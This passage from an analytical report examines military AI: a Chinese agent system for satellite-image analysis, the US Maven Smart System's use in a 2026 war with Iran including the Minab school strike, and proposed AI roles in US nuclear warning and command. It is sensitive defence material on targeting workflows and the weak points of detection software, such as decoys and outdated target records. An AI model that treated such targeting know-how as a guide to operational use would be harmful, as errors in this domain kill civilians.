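If a subtask fails, the language model analyses the error and the planning module looks up a remedy, such as allowing more time, sampling the image less densely or switching to another algorithm. The Star reports that in one port experiment, a recognition model failed because other tasks were using the graphics processors, and the system switched to a different model without human help.

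Recovery matters because a failure in any subtask can make the whole job fail. The researchers claim that 70% of tasks succeeded with the older method and 90% with theirs. For a job with four subtasks, that improvement would require raising each subtask's success rate from about 91.5% to 97.4%. The Star does not report the number of trials. If each method was tried ten times, the improvement would be two tasks, which could easily be luck.

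### What 144 seconds are worth

In the port test, the system cut analysis time by 42%, from 342 seconds to 198. The 144 seconds saved are a small share of the time a commander waits. The table divides a hypothetical 45-minute cycle into stages. The 5.7 minutes for analysis are the 342 seconds from the test, and the other durations are assumptions.

| Stage | Older method (minutes) | With the faster analysis (minutes) |
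|---|---|---|
| Tasking | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for the satellite and taking the image | 14 | 14 |
| Downlink and preparing the image | 9 | 9 |
| Detection, classification and related analysis | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Fusion with other sources | 6 | 6 |
| Delivery to a command post | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Total | 45 | 42.6 |

The agent system shortens the cycle by about 5%. Even software that finished instantly would shorten it by less than 13%. Screening images in orbit could save more time. If it reduced the downlink stage from nine minutes to three, it would save two and a half times as much as the agent system does.

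The time saved makes almost no difference against an air base, but the gain is larger than 5% if the target is moving. In this example, the satellite takes the image 25 minutes before delivery. By then, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 12.5 nautical miles of where it was imaged, an area of about 491 square nautical miles. Cutting the delay by 144 seconds reduces the radius to 11.3 nautical miles and the area to about 401 square nautical miles, which leaves 18% less sea to search.

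The faster analysis may also depend on having spare computing capacity. According to The Star, use of the ordinary processors rose from 34.2% to 67.8%, and use of the graphics processors rose by 148.4%. If the first two figures are averages over a whole run, the ordinary processors did the equivalent of 117 seconds of work at full load in the slower, 342-second run and 134 seconds in the faster, 198-second run, an increase of about 15%. Most of the speedup would then have come from using idle processors. A centre processing thousands of images in a crisis, with every processor already busy, would gain much less.

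### Finished is not the same as correct

None of these numbers measures accuracy. "Task success" most naturally means that the job ran to the end. The recovery mechanism in the patent application responds to subtasks that fail, but if a detector labels a barge a frigate, its subtask has still completed, and the next one builds on the wrong label. Some of the mechanism's remedies could also make mistakes more likely. Sampling an image less densely can miss small vessels, and a substitute algorithm is one that the planning module initially ranked lower.

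Accuracy matters more in a wide search because real targets are rare. Suppose software examines 10,000 image tiles of open sea, of which 20 contain a warship. If it finds 90% of the warships and wrongly flags only 1% of the other tiles, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in seven is real. An analyst would have to check every alert, or the system would have to filter out the false ones using data from an independent source.

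Chinese work from the past year suggests that how well AI recognises objects in satellite images still depends on the sensor and the scene. Zhi, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *一种基于混合专家组的多模态航天遥感图像统一检测模型*, write that radar and optical images differ so much that a single model struggles to learn both, so each satellite ends up needing its own detection model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *基于混合专家模型的航天遥感图像目标检测*, study ship detection across sea areas that differ significantly by region. Both teams use a "mixture of experts", a network whose parts specialise in different kinds of input. This may well help, but each part still has to learn from examples, and these may include few from the waters where a war breaks out. A broader review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Remote Sensing* (2026), lists mismatched data and the vulnerability of models to attack among the remaining challenges.

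An opponent can exploit these weaknesses by using camouflage to make the software miss a real ship or launcher, or decoys to make it report false ones. Nothing in The Star's account suggests that anyone tried to deceive the system during the port test, so its performance against deception is unknown. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA's buyers were asking contractors for software that could detect camouflaged targets, so they evidently did not consider the problem solved.

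*RSure-Agent* (2026) describes a partial remedy, an agent that verifies each tool's output before adding it to the material the language model reasons from. The agent can make at most ten tool calls per question, including retries. This kind of check is meant to catch errors such as the barge misidentified as a frigate, which the patent's retry mechanism would let through. It is less likely to help with a good decoy, because the detector has correctly found something that looks like a frigate. To expose the decoy, the system needs different evidence, such as heat, radio signals or an image from another angle, and someone has to decide that the extra delay is worth it.

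### How "target" became "targeting"

Kong's article says that the system can draw conclusions from what it sees and "act on them autonomously". The actions it describes all take place inside a computer: splitting up a request, choosing algorithms, running them and recovering from faults. The article uses the phrase "without human intervention" to describe recovering from failures and flagging ships in an image.

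The claim became stronger in later coverage. *Çin, uydu verilerini analiz edip otonom hedefleme yapabilen yapay zekâ sistemini tanıttı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, renames the product the "Autonomous Air Targeting System" and states that it can detect targets and act without human intervention. It adds that the system runs entirely on Chinese hardware and that its developers optimised it for Huawei's Ascend chips, a detail absent from The Star's reprint. The article lists two sources, the South China Morning Post article and a page from the AI search engine Perplexity.

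Part of the confusion comes from the word "target", which can mean any object to be detected, as it does in the PLA's procurement requests. Qi and colleagues describe extracting "ground object targets" for purposes including environmental monitoring, city planning and national defence. A system that interprets targets in this sense could count oil tanks or fishing boats. The published descriptions don't include the legal checks, weapon selection and approval that military targeting requires, or any connection to a weapon.

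The press has a point, however, about the people who carry out the intermediate steps. An analyst running the steps by hand would see the detector's raw output, notice that it had marked a crane as a ship, and try again. With the agent system, a person types the request and reads the result, and may never learn that the first model crashed and another replaced it. If the result went straight onto a live target list that feeds automated weapon assignment, nobody might look at the image. Someone would have to decide to connect the two systems that way, and the port test offers no evidence that anyone has.

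Public evidence supports classing the system as researched, or at most as tested for monitoring a port. Wang lists larger, real-world applications as future work.

### Who would pass the images to commanders

The PLA has a system for getting satellite data to its theatre commands, but the organisations that handle the data are changing. In 2024 the PLA split its Strategic Support Force into three arms that answer directly to the Central Military Commission, including the Aerospace Force, which runs space operations, and the Information Support Force, which runs the networks. Burke finds in *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* that, as of February 2026, most of the work of turning satellite data into battlefield support was moving from the Aerospace Force to the Information Support Force. It is unclear whether the PLA intends to complete the move. Burke works at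 a US Air Force research institute and relies on PLA textbooks, Chinese press reports and unit numbers.

Burke describes a division of labour that resembles the civil sequence. Some units collect information from reconnaissance and ocean-surveillance satellites, some build the communications links, and others process and catalogue the data for users to search. "Ground application" units turn the data into products for commanders and can also connect directly to weapon platforms. The commission expects the Information Support Force to lead the work of combining this information for the theatre commands. The Aerospace Force keeps control of the satellites. Burke also expects the two arms to keep sharing the Beidou navigation satellite links that contribute to missile reconnaissance and targeting.

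The change is meant to remove bottlenecks that delay the fusion of data from many sensors. It could speed up or slow down the process by more than anything the port test showed. A half-hour wait for one headquarters to release an image to another would outweigh the 144 seconds many times over.

The institute behind the agent system has ties to these organisations. Its study appeared in the journal of an Aerospace Force university. The institute and Shandong province are also setting up a civilian university in Jinan to train people for the Information Support Force and the commercial space industry. These ties make it easy to imagine a military version of the system, but they are not evidence that a PLA unit uses one.

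PLA writers have also looked abroad for ways to keep such a network working under attack. In November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine showed how useful commercial satellites could be, researchers at the Academy of Military Science set out what makes a space system resilient. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Perceptions of and Reactions to U.S. Military Activities*, they described a system of many dispersed satellites of different kinds that a force can regroup and repair at any time, and that can detect threats, strike back quickly and support joint operations at high risk. The reasoning is the same as for a kill web. PLA analysts concluded that Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites, was an application of this approach to resilience.

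China is now building networks of that kind. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, it had launched 368 satellites for two planned low-orbit communications constellations by 1 June 2026. These satellites don't take pictures, but if the PLA uses them to relay images, they could, without using AI, shorten the downlink and delivery stages, which take up 13 of the 45 minutes in the example.

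## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the closest American counterpart to Norinco's strike system, which tracks targets and plans attacks on them. Maven has been used in a war, while Norinco's system has appeared in an exercise and at a trade show. Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff choose a weapon for each. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in a campaign the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the buildings they hit included a primary school.

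### From drone video to every command

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. The project trained software to recognise objects such as vehicles and people in the video. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor soon after Google withdrew.

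Software that recognised objects solved only part of the problem. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that staff had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, a later head of the project who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System put those systems on one screen. Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. "Maven" can mean either the wider project, which still develops recognition software, or this platform, and from here on it means the platform.

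The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the test did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped identify them. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, calls this the first such US statement about particular strikes.

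By early 2026, all 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations by region or function, had licences for Maven. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

On 9 March, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Its funding is more stable as a result, though Congress still has to approve the money. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability,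 according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. When he gave the order, US forces had already used Maven against thousands of targets.

### One target, seven steps

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted air-defence radar beside an airfield. The table shows, step by step, how the software would handle the radar, as far as the process is known from public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and US doctrine.

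| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognises the radar and draws a yellow box around it | An analyst confirms or corrects the label |
| Nomination | Turns the detection into an entry in a targeting workflow | A user selects it with a few clicks |
| Review | Shows other images, intercepted signals and reports about the site on the same map | Analysts and lawyers check what it is, whether the law allows an attack and who is nearby |
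| Pairing | Ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, by time, distance and fuel | A user compares the options and picks one |
| Approval | Presents the proposed strike | A commander accepts or refuses it |
| Strike | Carries the order | A user gives the order, and a crew fires |
| Assessment | Shows video and images of the site afterwards | Staff judge the damage and decide whether to strike again |

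In the last column, the clicks are part of the software that Stanley demonstrated, while the legal and intelligence checks come from doctrine and orders. No public source shows whether Maven blocks a strike order until someone has completed those checks. Stanley's demonstration moves from detection to strike within one program, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. On the public evidence, people act several times between detection and attack, so the chain is not fully automated. The system belongs in the highest grade of evidence, "used in war", for both proposing targets and pairing them with weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on it for both.

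Fixed targets such as headquarters, depots and bases can skip the detection step. Staff load them into Maven from databases that intelligence agencies have built up over years. An analyst recorded each target at some point in the past, and review may be the only step at which anyone has a reason to look at the site again.

### What the language models added

Maven was in use for years before it had a language model. According to CSIS, users can now question the system in ordinary language and ask it for possible courses of action, and language models can search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. Other tools let staff analyse documents they upload, build their own assistants, or check the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

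Much of this comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, including a 2023 video of planned features. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published test accompanies either figure.

It is unclear which model the staff used. The Washington Post reported in March that planners used Anthropic's Claude, and CSIS also names Anthropic as the supplier. In June, however, Stanley credited Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, with the system's efficiency in the war. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he did so in a sworn statement for a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Task & Purpose confirmed that the statement is genuine, but Stanley was arguing that the data centre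 was vital to national security, so he had a reason to stress Grok's role.

Both accounts could be true if the models did different jobs or worked at different times. The Pentagon was already breaking with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. But another senior official, Emil Michael, said the department had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems and could not easily switch on others. His account makes a large role for Grok in the first days of the war hard to explain. Outsiders cannot test how often a model makes mistakes at its task until the Pentagon says which model did what.

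### What the war's figures count

Most of the figures for the campaign come from US officials, and several reached the public at conferences or in court. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the figure of 1,000 targets on the first day to the Washington Post. Democracy Now! cites a running total from the Trump administration as the war entered its 32nd day. The daily rates in the table are totals divided by the number of days.

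| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | Washington Post, CSIS and others |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | Stanley, in his sworn statement |
| After three weeks | Not given | 300 to 500 | CSIS, as Newsmax reports |
| First 31 days | 11,000 | 355 | Trump administration |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | Stanley, at a conference |

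The first day's pace was exceptional. Stanley's quoted words do not specify whether his 96 hours were the first four days. If they were, US forces struck about 333 targets a day on the second, third and fourth. They kept up roughly that pace for the next month. The opening strikes drew on earlier preparation. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. The later average of about 340 a day is therefore a better guide to what a headquarters can do with Maven once a war has started.

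What counts as a "target" also varies. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* uses the first-day figure of more than 1,000 for strike options that the software produced, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, uses it for targets that American and Israeli forces struck together. Stanley's figures of 2,000 munitions and 2,000 "distinct targets" suggest about one weapon per target. But a Reuters investigation, reported in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the attack on the compound beside the school hit at least seven buildings, including the school. Those buildings could be counted as one target or as seven.

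CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS does not name the campaign it used for comparison. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said the opening was twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, according to NDTV. If he was also counting targets, the United States could already strike about 500 a day in 2003. The number of targets hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, and no published comparison separates their contribution from the software's.

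The claim about saved staff has a clearer origin. Researchers from CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied XVIII Airborne Corps and found that about 20 people with Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the gain is surely real, since collecting data by hand used to take up so much of the work. But the corps achieved it in exercises, where choosing a wrong target does not kill anyone. Equal output also does not show that the smaller team caught as many mistakes.

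A more extreme figure is "a thousand decisions" an hour, which NDTV describes as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe. At that rate, one person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per object. That might be enough time to confirm that a box on a screen contains a tank, but not to check whether attacking it would be lawful. The figure is a slogan about sorting, not a measure of how fast anyone approved strikes in Iran.

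### How long did anyone look?

The average staff time per target can't be calculated without the number of reviewers and the hours each worked, and neither is public. The 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours work out to an average of one every 86 seconds. That interval would equal the review time only if one person had checked every target in turn during that day.

Other assumptions give very different answers for the same 1,000 targets:

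| Reviewers at work | Time available | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 14 days of 12 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 200 | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

These figures combine the time of everyone involved. If an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander share the 29 minutes equally, each has about seven minutes. Rejected targets also take time, so if staff reviewed two sites for every one they struck, the average time per site is half as long. A commander may also approve a whole list at once, in which case an average per target is a poor guide to how the approval was made.

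So the headline figures cannot show that anyone rushed, but they do limit how much time a very small staff could have spent on each target. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90% before the war, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Its sources were people with direct knowledge of the cuts. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is a little over four days for ten people working 12-hour days and about six weeks for one person.

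There is little direct testimony about Maven's speed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that staff in past conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking that they fitted the aims of the operation, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Their account does not cover how long people then spent reviewing the lists. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, but he gave no number.

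### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab on the first morning of the war. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian officials put the toll at 175. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry as of 26 November 2026. Most of the public information about Maven's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

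By their account, the error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 Iran had walled the school off from the compound and built separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. At least one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. In February 2026 the database still listed the site as a Guard facility, although the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

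Staff then fed the site into Maven with many others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. The civilian-harm team did not review the site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and officials do not know whether it would have caught the mistake.

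Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the strike to people working with outdated information. Bloomberg's sources also describe outdated information but count reliance on AI among the causes. These accounts are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and software then quickly passed it to other people who assumed the software had checked it. The public record does not show that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building, or that a language model chose it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack.

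US forces might have struck the school even without Maven, because the wrong entry was already in the database, and armies bombed the wrong buildings long before such software existed, as NATO did when it hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But a slower process might have produced a shorter list for the first day, without a disused corner of a naval compound on it, or given someone time to compare two satellite images. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. The Minab strike fits that description well, but the evidence does not show whether it would have happened without Maven.

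### Other cases

A strike in Syria ties AI more directly to the choice of target, though the evidence is weaker. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men as civilians and relies on Manson's book for the software's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as fighters.

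Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces began using Project Maven's software in December 2017. Civilian harm increased in the early years, and he found no evidence that AI reduced it. This counts against the claim that better recognition makes war safer for civilians, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted.

In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike the same day, in the town of Lamerd. The Lamerd strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Public accounts of this strike do not link it to AI-assisted targeting, so it should not count as evidence about Maven.

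### Who answers for the result

Cooper wrote during the war that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. The evidence on Minab doesn't contradict him, since people approved the strike and a crew fired the missiles. His assurance means that no machine attacks on its own authority, but it doesn't address how much the person approving a strike knows about the target. At Minab, the people in the chain apparently saw a label that was presented with confidence but was years out of date.

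In March, reporters asked Hegseth's office whether AI had played a role. The office referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the inquiry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that military users' ideas of what a tool does often differ from what the contract says.

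Each of these positions is defensible, but together they left no one clearly responsible for checking whether the database entry was still true. Analysts maintained the database, Palantir displayed its contents, Centcom's staff expected a warning that Palantir had apparently never promised, and commanders approved the result. Such a check was evidently possible, because after the strike Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says they have already caught some. Lewis attributes such omissions to the fact that militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians.

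The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. That duty belongs to those who plan and order an attack, whatever software they use and whoever is contracted to maintain the data. As software improves, more checks may count as feasible. If a program can compare a target record with recent imagery in seconds, a commander will have trouble arguing that there was no time to check.

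### What carries over to strategic forces

US Strategic Command, which would direct nuclear operations, is one of the combatant commands with Maven. When DefenseScoop asked the commands whether the change ordered in Feinberg's memo could disrupt their use of the system, Strategic Command referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment on security grounds. The joint spokesperson for Northern Command and the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the continent, said the two plan to broaden their use of Maven for homeland defence. A licence does not show that anyone uses the software for nuclear planning, but it does mean that nuclear and conventional commanders may monitor events through the same platform, drawing on some of the same sensors and databases. Shanahan's warning about ordinary systems that feed into nuclear decisions applies here.

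US Army leaders in Europe are preparing to handle at least 1,500 targets a day in a large war there, more than four times the daily average in Iran. One of their colonels called that number "beyond the human scope" without AI, according to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). In a war with Russia, some of those targets could be launchers or command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one of them had an outdated label, the United States could attack part of Russia's nuclear deterrent, believing it was a conventional missile unit.

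The comparison with nuclear use itself is much weaker. Maven's main benefit is that it lets a small staff process hundreds of targets a day. A nuclear decision involves one president and a small set of plans that staff have prepared in advance, so a shortage of analysts does not limit it. If the president had only minutes to decide, the urgent question would be whether an attack was really under way, and the Iran war did not test Maven's ability to help answer it.

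The planning stage is more like the Minab case, since nuclear planners also work from target records that can go out of date. But they normally have months to check those records, which Centcom's staff did not have in February. After Minab, Palantir could add a check for Centcom to use on the next target, whereas a nuclear force could not count on another chance to learn from a mistake.

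## AI in United States nuclear warning, planning and command

The network that would warn a US president of a nuclear attack and transmit an order to respond has relied on automation since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) begins its history of this automation with SAGE, an air-defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. By the 1970s, software was detecting the heat of missile motors in satellite data. Since 2024, the heads of US Strategic Command have pressed for newer kinds of AI, mainly to sort information and prepare options faster, while promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

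Strategic Command's missions include nuclear operations, the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network and missile threat assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The network grew piece by piece, and Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components. Most of its systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

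### From the first heat to the launch order

US infrared satellites detect missiles within minutes of liftoff. Software identifies the launches, estimates the missiles' paths and passes the result to operators, who have to validate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes this as rule-based AI, which means that people write the rules instead of the software learning them from examples.

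Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere detect the missiles once they rise above the horizon. Under American practice, warning must come from independent sources that rely on different physical effects, a requirement called dual phenomenology. An infrared sensor might mistake a bright reflection for a rocket motor, but a radar would not show a missile heading towards North Dakota.

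Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other headquarters then judge how many missiles are coming and where they will land. They discuss the early data in a threat conference. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre. Participants follow a script so that nobody skips a check.

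The president can choose from prepared strike options or ask for one adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes on a card. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. The president could also wait, and the United States deliberately does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations or after the whole attack had landed.

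If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people have to act together. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

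| Step | Role of AI | Status on the public record | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognising launches and estimating paths | Fielded, with rule-based software | Validate the report |
| Confirmation | Combining data from many sensors | Fielded; newer methods proposed | Check that independent sensors agree |
| Assessment and conference | Summarising the situation, forecasting an opponent's moves | Proposed | Judge whether the attack is real and advise the president |
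| Presidential decision | Preparing options faster | Proposed; policy excludes AI from the choice itself | The president decides |
| Transmission | Finding the fastest secure route for the order | Proposed | Crews authenticate the order and carry it out |

People have to act at several points in the chain from detection to launch, so it is far from fully automated. AI would mostly affect what those people see and how soon they see it.

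### Warning, decision support and targeting

The case for AI is most developed in warning. Mishra and Reiner describe NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. The data used to be stored in separate systems, and NORAD reports that operators now assess threats faster. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered surroundings.

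New sensors complicate this work. The Pentagon formally certifies its main missile-warning satellites to make sure they work exactly as intended, even under attack. It is now adding many cheaper satellites in various orbits, and Hays warns that forces are deploying such networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them. He asks how much weight officers should give the new satellites' lower-quality data. Software that combines certified and uncertified sources has to weight each one, and an officer who sees only the combined picture may not know how they were weighted.

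Specialists disagree about how risky AI is in early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which drew on a workshop of thirty people from government, universities and think tanks, lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses. The federation's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* puts it among the uses with much higher stakes. Hays gives his highest risk rating to automated threat assessment that relies on opaque models and reduces the time humans have to decide. The workshop participants were considering rule-based software that merges data streams. The danger rises when software also interprets the data, for example by estimating that a group of launches is an attack rather than a test.

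Decision support begins once there is a threat to interpret. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that combine sensor data, intelligence reports and messages so that commanders can compare courses of action. Hays suggests that AI could also simulate an opponent's reaction to each American move and point out options that staff had missed. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered such predictions risky because there is little factual data about how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis. A program can learn what a missile plume looks like from thousands of test flights and space launches, but there is no comparable record of Russian presidents deciding whether to escalate after a limited nuclear strike.

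Adaptive targeting means updating targets and strike options as events unfold. If Russia has already fired the missiles in one group of silos, for instance, destroying those silos achieves less, and staff might want to redirect or withhold the weapons assigned to them. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reorder targets as new intelligence arrives, though they regard this as secondary to warning and decision support. After an attack, AI might also help establish which American forces and communication links had survived. Hays rates AI-assisted targeting as a medium risk because software could misread an opponent's intentions when the evidence is ambiguous.

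Using AI to send orders is a smaller proposal with a less obvious danger. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wants software to choose a message's route because a human operator could not tell which of 100 paths an enemy had compromised (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). Hays points out that automatic rerouting might accidentally leave out an important decision-maker, which would shift authority in practice without anyone having ordered it.

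Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends partly on how AI is defined. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. The Federation of American Scientists had reported in June 2025 that AI was already in parts of the American system, but it counts rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan apparently means newer systems. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's testimony in March 2025, in which the command looked for ways towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML stands for machine learning).

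Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency or its laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command network, and some of the work tests whether the models themselves create nuclear risks. These collaborations show that the government is interested in language models, but they do not show that one is used in a missile-warning centre. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that much of the network was too old to run modern AI, and could not establish whether officials were considering generative AI for it.

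### What Strategic Command's leaders have said

The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy mentioned new technologies for displaying information and analysing data, but not AI. In October 2024 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he also called for research into cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and the ways AI might indirectly enter nuclear decisions. So when Strategic Command asked for the technology, it already knew about much the same dangers that Shanahan would emphasise a year later.

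In November 2024, Cotton said that if a president asked him for a plan, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He wanted AI to help process intelligence and track the condition of his forces. He denied any interest in a machine like the WOPR, the computer that takes control of the American arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, he said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, "informing" would cover an analyst's check on a satellite report as well as the president's choice, but the testimony does not specify which actions count as critical.

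Neuman's practical reason for keeping people involved was that AI is only as good as its data and may give no sign that someone has corrupted the data. The argument is sound, but a person who sees only the software's output cannot detect the corruption either. The person needs another source of information, such as a telephone line to the radar station, and enough time to use it.

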